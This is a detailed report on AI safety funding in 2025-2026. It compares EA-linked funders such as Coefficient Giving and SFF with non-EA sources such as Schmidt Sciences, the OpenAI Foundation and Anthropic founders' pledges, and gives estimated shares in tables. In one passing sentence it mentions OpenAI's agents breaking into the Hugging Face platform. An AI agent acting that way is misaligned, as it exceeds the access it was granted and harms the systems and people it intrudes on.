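Awards were planned in two tiers, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences runs the competition, but whichever partner pays for a project may add its own conditions. One criterion was whether commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem, which fits charities better than it fits Google DeepMind, a commercial company.

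Schmidt Sciences funds large projects through yearly gifts, and the later gifts depend on progress. A three-year award of $3 million may therefore guarantee only the first $1 million. The foundation will pay several years in advance if a university needs that to hire someone. It also limits overheads to 10%, far below what large American universities usually charge the federal government. This leaves more money for research, but an independent nonprofit has to cover its rent and managers' salaries from other sources.

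### Late decisions and an absent director

The first two calls closed in May, and the foundation had promised decisions in the summer. According to Manifund, it had still not announced any winners by 1 November. It may have told some applicants privately. The multi-agent call closed in August, with winners due in the autumn, so that decision was not yet late. By 1 November the foundation had removed its AI calls from its funding opportunities page, which listed only a call on cutting emissions from city transport.

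Belinsky had left in July for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. He had also directed Schmidt Sciences' AI institute, and in November the Schmidt Sciences website still named no successor for either job. His departure may explain some of the delay, but so could an unusually large number of proposals, and Schmidt Sciences has given no reason. Within about a year of launch, OpenAI's Fast Grants and the Alignment Project also lost the people who had built them. The programmes are small enough that losing one or two specialists matters, and funders with far more money want to hire them.

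### Advisers from effective altruism

The money comes from the Schmidts, with none from EA sources. It is linked to the AI industry because Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Google DeepMind is a partner in the joint call.

The foundation's staff choose the grants with outside reviewers, whom the calls do not name. Manifund lists the members of the programme's advisory board. Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford, Yonadav Shavit has worked at OpenAI, and Mark Greaves is a vice president of the foundation. Ajeya Cotra spent years at Open Philanthropy, where she wrote a well-known forecast of when AI might transform the economy. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the EA-linked backer of the Alignment Project, which he founded in 2023 after working as a portfolio manager at BlackRock.

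As members of the advisory board, Cotra and Zhang can recommend subjects and people, and tell the staff what other funders are already paying for. Their membership is weak evidence of control, because the calls do not give the board a vote on grants and the Schmidts can ignore its advice. The staff may also have invited an adviser because they wanted a view they did not share.

The first round was about testing language models, a familiar topic in computer science. The 2026 agenda begins with misaligned goals and ends with the supervision of superhuman AI. It cites research from Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which EA-linked donors have supported. The advisers may have encouraged the change, but by then these ideas had spread well beyond EA, and the UK government and OpenAI had funded work on the same problems. Judged by who chooses the grants, the programme looks independent,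 with some EA influence on the research it requests.

Most recipients are university researchers, and the rules favour them. Nonprofits can apply, but companies cannot lead a project in the joint call, and independent researchers need an institution to manage the money. The interpretability and multi-agent calls exclude lobbying and efforts to influence legislation. Safety nonprofits heard about the main call, which appeared on LessWrong and on the opportunities board of effectivealtruism.org, as *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The foundation has yet to publish the awards that will show how many of these nonprofits benefit.

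### The same donor in several programmes

Schmidt money has gone into most of the non-EA programmes since 2023.

| Programme | Announced | Total | Other donors | Schmidt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | over $10 million | Four AI companies, two foundations, Jaan Tallinn | not published |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI | not published |
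| Schmidt Sciences' first safety round | February 2025 | $10 million | None in cash | all of it |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million by February 2026 | 15 other backers | not published |
| Multi-agent call | June 2026 | up to $10 million | Google DeepMind, ARIA, Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org | not published |

When Schmidt Sciences (2025) joined the Alignment Project, it said the coalition planned to spend up to $20 million but did not state its own contribution. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's total funding across the five programmes could be anywhere from a little over $10 million to several times that.

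A list of five programmes therefore makes the field's new support look more varied than it is. OpenAI is also a donor to three of them, and ARIA to two. If the Schmidts lost interest, the foundation's own programme would stop and the others would lose a partner. Existing projects would suffer less than the table suggests, because the Fast Grants are over, the AI Safety Fund is nearly spent and the Alignment Project's grantees already have their agreements. The loss would fall mainly on university researchers seeking the next round of grants.

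## The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's share sale and other new money in 2026

The non-EA programmes that began between 2023 and 2025 each offered at most tens of millions of dollars. Much larger potential sources of funding emerged in 2026, and most of them are shares in the companies whose models safety researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their shares, took their company public in November 2026. Outside safety researchers had received very little of this money by then.

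### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and gives

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It took its present name in October 2025, when OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists the Foundation's holdings as $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The stake has probably gained value since. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, although new shares sold during that time reduce the Foundation's percentage.

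The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its assets. Nearly all of that went to 208 American community organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and few of them work mainly on technology. Manifund counts no AI safety grants from the Foundation that year.

Its long-term promise is far larger. The Associated Press (2025) reported that by December 2025 OpenAI had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of the technology, but had not said how quickly it would spend the money. There is no public split between the two causes. In 2026 the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over the next year for health, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years.

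### The missing list of resilience grants

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme and described its purpose in the essay *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would name them soon. By 1 November, according to Manifund, it had not published a list. The headlines on the Foundation's Danish news page, which run into October, cover city services, health data and forecasts for small farmers, but do not mention any resilience grantees.

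The Foundation has been open about its other grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described several of the projects by name. Two weeks later, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced the 163 nonprofits sharing $50 million. A shortage of staff may explain the difference. Only three people on the resilience team are publicly known, and in August the Foundation was telling potential recruits that much of the organisation was "still left to build". Some recipients in biosecurity or cybersecurity may also prefer to stay anonymous, though this is a guess.

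Until a list is published, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million is for AI safety research. If the four subjects got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33 million, slightly less than the funding for the British government's Alignment Project. In November the Foundation was still advertising for a programme officer for AI model safety, so this may be the least developed part of the portfolio. The Foundation does not take applications for safety work.

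Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication cited by Manifund, reported in late September that the Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. The Foundation's target of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements rather than money paid out.

OpenAI's wealth pays for the programme and an OpenAI co-founder runs it, so its funding and leadership are independent of effective altruism. But it has recruited from other funders. According to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-seeking software, Michael Belinsky came from Schmidt Sciences, and Jacob Trefethen, formerly of Coefficient Giving, leads the health programme.

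### Paul Christiano's seat

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, which appears to be slightly wrong. An Italian news report, *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), describes him as a full member of the Foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the company's, and his statement mentions only the nonprofit.

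He sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages the risks of its models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal beliefs.

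The committee supervises the company, and there is no sign that it picks grantees, so Christiano's appointment changes little about who gets the Foundation's money. But it gives the founder of a research group that EA-linked donors supported a vote on the board of a much richer non-EA funder.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, and the price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That "fully diluted" valuation includes stock options and other shares that staff may receive later. Without them, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17.

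The proceeds of the sale belong to the company, which needs them for computing. Any money for charity has to come from people who already owned shares. The seven co-founders held almost $20 billion each, or a little more, by Reuters estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. They plan to donate 80% of their equity, which at the offering price comes to:

7 × $20 billion × 0.8 = $112 billion

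Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund and matching some staff donations. The fund, the staff pledges and the matches could provide $156 billion for philanthropy, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. It is unclear whether this figure includes the founders' $112 billion pledge. At the offering price, 5% of the company would be worth $55 billion to $75 billion, which together with the founders' pledge exceeds $156 billion, so the total either leaves out some of the founders' money or uses a lower value for the fund.

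The share marketplace Hill estimates that 598 employees could hold at least $100 million each, or about $60 billion in total. If they gave away a tenth of that, it would come to $6 billion. Pledged money has not necessarily been paid, though, and the publicly reported terms do not include a schedule.

### How much could reach AI safety, and when

The founders have not published a breakdown by cause. The table shows a wide range even for their pledge alone. It assumes that the shares keep their offering price and that the founders give equal amounts each year.

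| Years over which the founders give $112 billion | 2% for AI safety | 10% for AI safety | 25% for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $224 million a year | $1.1 billion a year | $2.8 billion a year |
| 20 | $112 million a year | $560 million a year | $1.4 billion a year |
| 40 | $56 million a year | $280 million a year | $700 million a year |

Coefficient Giving's AI-related grants were roughly $400 million in 2025. Anthropic's founders would give more than that a year if they gave 10% to safety over 20 years, but not if they gave 2% over ten. They might favour AI safety because they work on it, but they may think Anthropic's own research is the best use of safety money and give mostly to health or poverty.

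Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers all causes, and it assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. OpenAI is not expected to list before 2027. Berger also has an interest in the subject, because his organisation wants to advise the new donors.

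The money will probably arrive slowly. Company insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, and large holders tend to sell gradually to avoid pushing down the price. Grantmakers then have to find worthwhile projects. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026), by a former Coefficient grantmaker, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. If they had to distribute $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to give away because there are so few grantmakers. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and would benefit from more applicants, but the OpenAI Foundation's experience with $130 million and a tiny team suggests the problem is real.

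### Would this be EA money?

Anthropic's founders have close ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose partnership with Good Ventures grew into Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind SFF, led the company's first big funding round in 2021. But Anthropic's leaders have generally avoided calling themselves effective altruists. The founders made their fortunes by selling AI, while Moskovitz and Tallinn made theirs before they became large safety donors.

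It would therefore be misleading to call all of the $112 billion EA money, or none of it. Who chooses the grants will matter more. Coefficient appointed a managing director in October 2026 to expand its advice to major philanthropists. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser with roots in the movement, advises people who give at least $1 million a year. A founder or employee who follows their recommendations is putting new money through an EA-linked selection process, even without having read any of the movement's literature, whereas one who sets up a foundation and hires scientists to run it is not.

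The scarcity of grantmakers makes the first route more likely, at least for AI safety in the early years, because so many experienced grantmakers work for EA-linked organisations. Gifts to malaria or cancer research would depend much less on them. The Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify until Anthropic's arrangements for choosing its grants are clear.

### Four smaller entrants

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, will give British researchers $250 million of computing over five years. That is $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's total funding. It would mainly help groups whose experiments are limited by computing power, especially universities.

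AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It pays university-led teams to study the interpretability, robustness, control and assurance of AI systems. Its second call was open to US universities, with abstracts due by 6 November 2026. It offered about $1.5 million for a year's work, more than three times the average award in the AI Safety Fund's second cohort. Nonprofit laboratories such as Redwood Research could benefit only by working with a university.

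Mercor, which supplies AI companies with human experts to help train their models, announced a $5 million safety fund in September. The fund can cover researchers' hours, the cost of using commercial models and the time of experts on Mercor's platform, so Mercor may get some of the money back as revenue. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and startups that sell AI training data, which compete with Mercor, cannot apply.

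Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years, or €7 million to €17 million a year. His Berlin foundation supports individuals and young organisations anywhere, asks for a proposal of one to three pages, and aims to reply within 21 days. Its earlier grantees include Apollo Research and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which an AI company would be unlikely to fund. Of the four programmes, Beckers's is the closest to what EA-linked funders do and the most useful to a small group that needs a second donor. These figures come from Manifund.

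### Many donors, one source of risk

After FTX collapsed, more donors seemed an obvious protection. But this works only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose two donors each pay half of a laboratory's budget, and each has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If only a crash in AI shares would make either donor stop giving, the chance that both stop is 10%, and a third or fourth donor with the same exposure would not reduce it.

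Much of the field's new money is exposed in this way. The OpenAI Foundation depends on OpenAI's value, the Anthropic donors on Anthropic's, and Nvidia and Mercor on spending by AI companies. Some older donors are partly exposed too. Tallinn's co-investors in Anthropic in 2021 included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic, which also funds safety work. It is unclear how much of their stakes they still hold. Moskovitz's main fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, has invested heavily in AI.

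Stan warned that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example was Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and was one of the two groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The example is imperfect because Coefficient's existing money did not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic going public, so her point applies better to future funding.

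The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge depends on an unstable share price. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, which made the pledge worth about $150 billion, and closed at $97.17, which made it worth $131 billion. The $19 billion fall is more than 500 times the value of the Alignment Project. Investors were already nervous about the cost of AI infrastructure and the valuations of chipmakers, and in November OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation than the $1.4 trillion it had sought.

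Now that Anthropic is public, its owners can sell their shares more easily. A founder who sells $10 billion of stock and buys government bonds has a secure charitable budget, whatever happens to AI. The listing may reduce the risk to donors' giving in the long run, if they sell. Most of the wealth behind the FTX Future Fund vanished before anyone could move it into other assets.

The size of the pledge also offers some protection. If the shares lost 80% of their value, the founders' gift would still be worth over $22 billion. A tenth of that is $2.2 billion, far more than all the non-EA programmes of 2023 to 2025 combined. A crash would hurt most if safety organisations had already hired staff and signed leases expecting prices to keep rising. They can limit the damage by asking for several years' money upfront or by holding larger reserves than the Long-Term Future Fund had in 2023.

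Safety work might matter less after a crash if the cause was that AI had disappointed, but Anthropic's shares could also fall because a competitor sells equally capable models for less, or because computing costs too much. Neither would make powerful AI any safer. Price competition might even lead companies to cut their own safety spending just as outside donors ran short of money. Public funders such as AISI, ARIA and the agencies behind AI Forge are the best protection against this, since their budgets do not move directly with share prices. Their money has other weaknesses, as the Alignment Project's missing second round shows.

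### Will grantees criticise the people who pay them?

Grants from AI companies have raised conflicts of interest since 2023, and the new wealth makes these conflicts harder to avoid. A researcher can avoid money from a company's grant programme more easily than money that began as company shares and passed through a founder's foundation and then an adviser's fund.

AI safety grants paid up to late 2026 came from several sources, contrary to the Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic's leadership is roughly the sole funder of the field. Moskovitz and Tuna finance most of Coefficient's giving. Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied all $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round. The British government and the Schmidts also fund safety research. The Astralis Foundation, which expected to raise about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees.

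The claim is more plausible as a forecast, because at the higher rates in the table above the founders alone could outspend every other donor. The public record is also incomplete, since Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund do not name most of their donors. Anthropic staff may therefore already give more than outsiders can measure, but they are still far from being the only funders.

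On 22 October 2026 Coefficient said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would donate all their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The aim is to avoid a conflict of interest, so that Coefficient's funding of AI policy does not depend on whether a new law would hurt those companies. The malaria charity expects the investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although their eventual value is uncertain.

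This is a real safeguard because Coefficient gains nothing financially when one of those companies does well. But the policy is a default, so exceptions are possible, and it doesn't stop a funder from sympathising with founders it chose to back. It also doesn't cover donors who come to Coefficient for advice while still holding billions of dollars in AI shares. A policy group that wanted strict limits on Anthropic would have to consider whether those limits would make its next funder poorer.

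Some people think the damage has already happened. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* wrote that AI companies had "heavily captured" AI safety, and took Christiano's appointment as a commitment not to speak frankly about them. But in the statement, Christiano said that most people could die if companies built superintelligence without better alignment, and that OpenAI was not on track to prevent this. So far, his association with the company has not stopped him from criticizing it publicly. But someone of his standing can easily find other work, and a junior researcher who depends on one grant may be less willing to speak out.

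Donors can reduce the pressure by how they give. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are unrestricted, and recipients need not use OpenAI's products. It could offer the same terms to people who test OpenAI's models, preferably for several years at a time, so that a critical report would not immediately put salaries at risk. Employees' gifts may also create less pressure than they seem to, because a grantee supported by 50 Anthropic employees need not fear offending any one of them. That protection disappears if all 50 rely on the same adviser, or if a report threatens the value of their unsold shares.

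## How fast effective-altruist funders grew, and the shares compared

EA-linked funders expected to give about $1.6 billion to AI safety in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2025. The government, company and Schmidt programmes grew more slowly, so their share of the total fell. Whether non-EA funders as a whole increased their share depends almost entirely on the OpenAI Foundation, whose expected $250 million had not appeared in any public list of grants by November.

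### Coefficient Giving's own totals

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who enter the field). In September 2026, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that the year's total was on track to pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity grants.

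The speed of this growth seems to have surprised Coefficient Giving. In its March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would be busy starting organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. He preferred that to a quick rise. Six months later, the organisation expected to nearly triple its total.

Technical research grew fastest in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million across more than 200 grants. If those sums are part of the larger totals, everything else grew about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

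### Why other counts disagree

Estimates of this donor's 2024 giving range from $46 million, for its technical research team alone, to $168 million, which also includes security and fieldbuilding. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the figure at $63.6 million, based on the public grants database and counting only research on the risks of advanced AI.

The database also generally left out grants that Open Philanthropy advised for donors other than Good Ventures, to avoid taking credit for their money, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Across all causes, those donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million of just over $1 billion, so Moskovitz and Tuna still provided roughly four-fifths.

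For 2025, the public database shows more than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million. Manifund gets $409 million by adding the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324 million) to the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund ($85 million). Coefficient's figure appears to leave out AI policy, which would explain why it is lower. But it is also higher than the total for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, so the two counts must cover different sets of grants, and nobody has published a reconciliation.

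The database is far behind for 2026. In the autumn it showed $287 million across the two funds, less than Coefficient had committed in August. Three announced awards were missing, including those to Resolution and Redwood Research.

### Why Coefficient sped up

Berger concluded in early 2025 that the organisation had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, which had made the organisation slow to notice that better models were making the research more productive. Studying whether a model will resist retraining, for example, requires a model capable of trying to, and by then such models existed. The team responded with a call for proposals worth at least $40 million and a shorter approval process. By the end of the year it had given almost four times that amount, including grants made outside the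 call.

In September 2026, the head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave two further reasons. The first was that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale, might arrive within a few years. As evidence, they cited rapid progress in models, especially in programming, and the revenue growth of AI companies. The second was an expected surge in donations from AI wealth. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so on this view a grant in 2026 is worth more than the same grant two years later, and groups that have already grown will be able to use the new donors' money well.

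Coefficient Giving changed its procedures to match, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Most of the grants over $20 million that its catastrophic-risk teams have made date from 2026.

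Some of this growth will buy the same work at a higher price. Coefficient encourages grantees to spend more on computing and to raise salaries to compete for staff. It calls the dollar figures a proxy and expects to keep refusing many good proposals. It says its own staff's time is the main limit on how much more it can do.

The argument from the coming wave also depends on the forecast being right. In the summer of 2026, the compiler of Manifund's bulletin observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI had become famous, but new donors had not yet brought much money. If they stay away, the field will have grown through Coefficient's funding but will still depend on it.

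### The other EA-linked funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round, with Jaan Tallinn as the only donor, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). For 2026 it planned $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, again with Tallinn alone. Then Dustin Moskovitz joined, and the main round came to about $64 million. Tallinn's part of the recommended grants is $34.1 million, about the same as the year before, and Moskovitz's is $29 million, or 46%. Almost all the growth therefore came from Moskovitz, who already finances the largest funder.

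The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) total remains provisional. It fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement, and SFF warned of further changes. Most, but not all, of the money goes to reducing risks from AI. SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that in 2024 it ran a separate round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", controls built into AI chips, in addition to its ordinary round. Extra rounds like this may help explain why totals for 2024 range from $20 million to $41 million.

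Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Its 2026 total is uncertain. In the summer, Manifund estimated $350 million by doubling the half-year increase in a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. By November the estimate was $200 million, based on a hiring page that Longview has since removed. If the website was right, Longview had already directed $177 million by June, and $200 million may be too low.

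Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that started in 2019 under another name, gave about $30 million in 2025. It planned to give "up to $100m" in 2026, but that total also covers animal welfare and its work on reasoning and democracy, so $100 million is an upper limit on its planned AI safety funding.

The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. It had "mobilized" over $60 million by August 2026 and aimed for about $100 million by the end of the year. These figures don't measure grants made. Astralis aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027, which suggests that much of the money it raised in 2026 will be granted a year later.

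Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It recruits evaluators, most of them long-standing figures in the AI safety community, to recommend grants to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Donors keep control of their money and pay a 5% fee, which the platform splits with the evaluators. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, described plans for a first round of about $20 million. By November the site gave an expected total of $45 million but did not yet include the results. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, Moskovitz had offered about $5 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund had offered about $2 million of the money it had left when it closed.

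Small grants to individuals have shifted from the Long-Term Future Fund to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports. The fund recorded only $1.2 million of grants in 2025, after years of $5 million to $6 million. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, with an average of about $7,000.

Manifund (2026) describes the totals in its grants database, Trace, as best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. These guesses can be far apart. Trace put the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while Manifund's own bulletin put it at $40 million, based on private messages. Guesses can also get the trend wrong. *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update*, a forum post, used a rough figure for 2025 to conclude that EA grantmaking had been falling steadily since 2022. Coefficient later reported that its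 giving across all causes had risen by more than half in 2025.

### Funders by year

The table below is in millions of dollars. For EA-linked funders, the 2025 and 2026 figures are Manifund's estimates of 1 November 2026. Coefficient's 2024 figure is its own total, and Longview's is an upper limit calculated from its statement that its giving more than doubled. The other 2024 figures for EA-linked funders come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which for SFF counts only AI safety grants.

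The UK figures are based on assumptions about timing and an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound. The Alignment Project's £27 million converts to $36 million, spread over 2026 and 2027, when its projects run. The Systemic AI Safety Grants are counted in 2025, and the Challenge Fund's £5 million is spread over 2025 and 2026. ARIA's Safeguarded AI is counted as £37 million over four years, excluding its cybersecurity projects. The National Science Foundation's figure excludes the quarter that Open Philanthropy paid.

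| Funder | Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | EA-linked | 168 | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | EA-linked | under 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | EA-linked | no figure | 30 | up to 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | EA-linked, doubtful | no figure | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | EA-linked | 13 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | EA-linked | 0 | 0 | 45 |
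| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | EA-linked | no figure | 15 | 40 |
| BlueDot Impact, Manifund, Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | EA-linked | 6 | 7 | 23 |
| **EA-linked total** | | **217** | **556** | **1,572** |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-EA | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| UK AI Security Institute's three programmes | Non-EA | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Non-EA | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Non-EA | 12 | 12 | 12 |
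| Jan Beckers's fund | Non-EA | no figure | no figure | 10 |
| Mercor | Non-EA | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AI Safety Fund | Non-EA | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | Non-EA | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| National Science Foundation | Non-EA | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Non-EA total** | | **33** | **35** | **318** |

The comparison has other gaps. The multi-agent call that Schmidt Sciences runs with Google DeepMind had no winners by November, and Nvidia's computing should be counted separately. Manifund's list also misses some safety grants from ordinary foundations. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings between leading scientists from different countries on AI risk. Schmidt Sciences gave more than 30 times the larger amount in 2025.

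### Working out the non-EA share

The narrowest calculation of the share uses Manifund's list alone, where the only non-EA funders are Schmidt Sciences, the OpenAI Foundation and Beckers. Adding the UK and company programmes from the table gives a fairer picture. The last two rows below also treat funders as non-EA where their classification is doubtful.

| What the calculation includes | 2025 | 2026 without the OpenAI Foundation | 2026 with it |
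|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's list alone | 10 of 566 = 1.8% | 30 of 1,602 = 1.9% | 280 of 1,852 = 15% |
| UK and company programmes added | 35 of 591 = 5.9% | 68 of 1,640 = 4.1% | 318 of 1,890 = 17% |
| Astralis also moved to non-EA | no figure | 168 of 1,640 = 10% | 418 of 1,890 = 22% |
| Astralis and Longview both moved | 95 of 591 = 16% | 368 of 1,640 = 22% | 618 of 1,890 = 33% |

Astralis is hard to classify. No single donor dominates it, but it has links to effective altruism. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that the new fund's head, Lowe Lundin, previously led Astralis's AI grantmaking. One employee's career is weak evidence about a dozen donors, so a reader could count Astralis as inside or outside the movement.

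Longview's advisers have roots in effective altruism and choose the grants, so Longview is EA-linked by the definition used here. Moving it out of that group would make sense only if funders were classified solely by where their money came from, and even then, the donors' names are mostly private.

The 4.1% share could also be too high. Beckers supports some of the same groups as EA-linked donors, and Astralis quotes him on its homepage. Counting his fund as EA-linked would lower the share to 3.5%.

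#### How much the OpenAI Foundation changes

With the UK and company programmes included, the OpenAI Foundation alone raises the non-EA share for 2026 from 4% to 17%. That assumes the Foundation gives $250 million, a figure Manifund extrapolated from the $130 million of unpublished resilience grants and the Foundation's $1 billion target for all its programmes. If it gives only the $130 million, the share is 11%.

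The subjects don't match either. Model safety is only one of the resilience programme's four subjects, and Coefficient's total leaves out biosecurity, which is another. If a quarter of the $250 million went to the safety of AI models, the non-EA share would be:

(68 + 62.5) ÷ (1,640 + 62.5) ≈ 8%

Anyone who quotes a single number for 2026 is therefore mostly stating a view about one foundation that has published no list.

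#### Other ways the figures could be wrong

Coefficient records the full value of a multi-year grant in the year of the award, while the table spreads the British money over several years. This difference makes non-EA funders look smaller. Recording the Alignment Project's full $36 million under 2026, and adding half of ARIA's £22 million for cybersecurity, raises the share from 4.1% to 6%.

Double counting also lowers the non-EA share, because some EA-linked funders pass on one another's money. Leaving out BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor would remove $68 million, which is more than the likely overlap. The non-EA share would still be only 4.3% without the OpenAI Foundation, or 17.5% with it.

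### More money, smaller share

Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, non-EA funders gave about $33 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $68 million in 2026. Their share of the total was at most 13% in 2024, then 6% in 2025 and 4% in 2026. The 13% is a maximum because the table lacks 2024 figures for several EA-linked funders.

Funders outside effective altruism nearly doubled their giving between 2025 and 2026, but their share fell because EA-linked giving rose 2.8 times. They would have needed to give about $100 million in 2026 to keep their 2025 share of 6%.

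When a government adds £12 million to a fund, the new money helps its recipients but does not necessarily make the field less dependent on EA donors, because Coefficient committed the equivalent of that amount about every 34 hours in August 2026.

EA-linked giving also became a little less concentrated. Coefficient's share fell from about 74% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, as the other funders' combined total rose from $147 million to $572 million. These figures overstate the drop in concentration, because Moskovitz's money now reaches grantees through SFF and Lightcone Commons as well as Coefficient.

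### Technical research alone

Companies and governments have paid mostly for technical research, while EA-linked donors also pay for training, policy work and the running costs of organisations. The non-EA share of funding is therefore larger when only technical work is counted.

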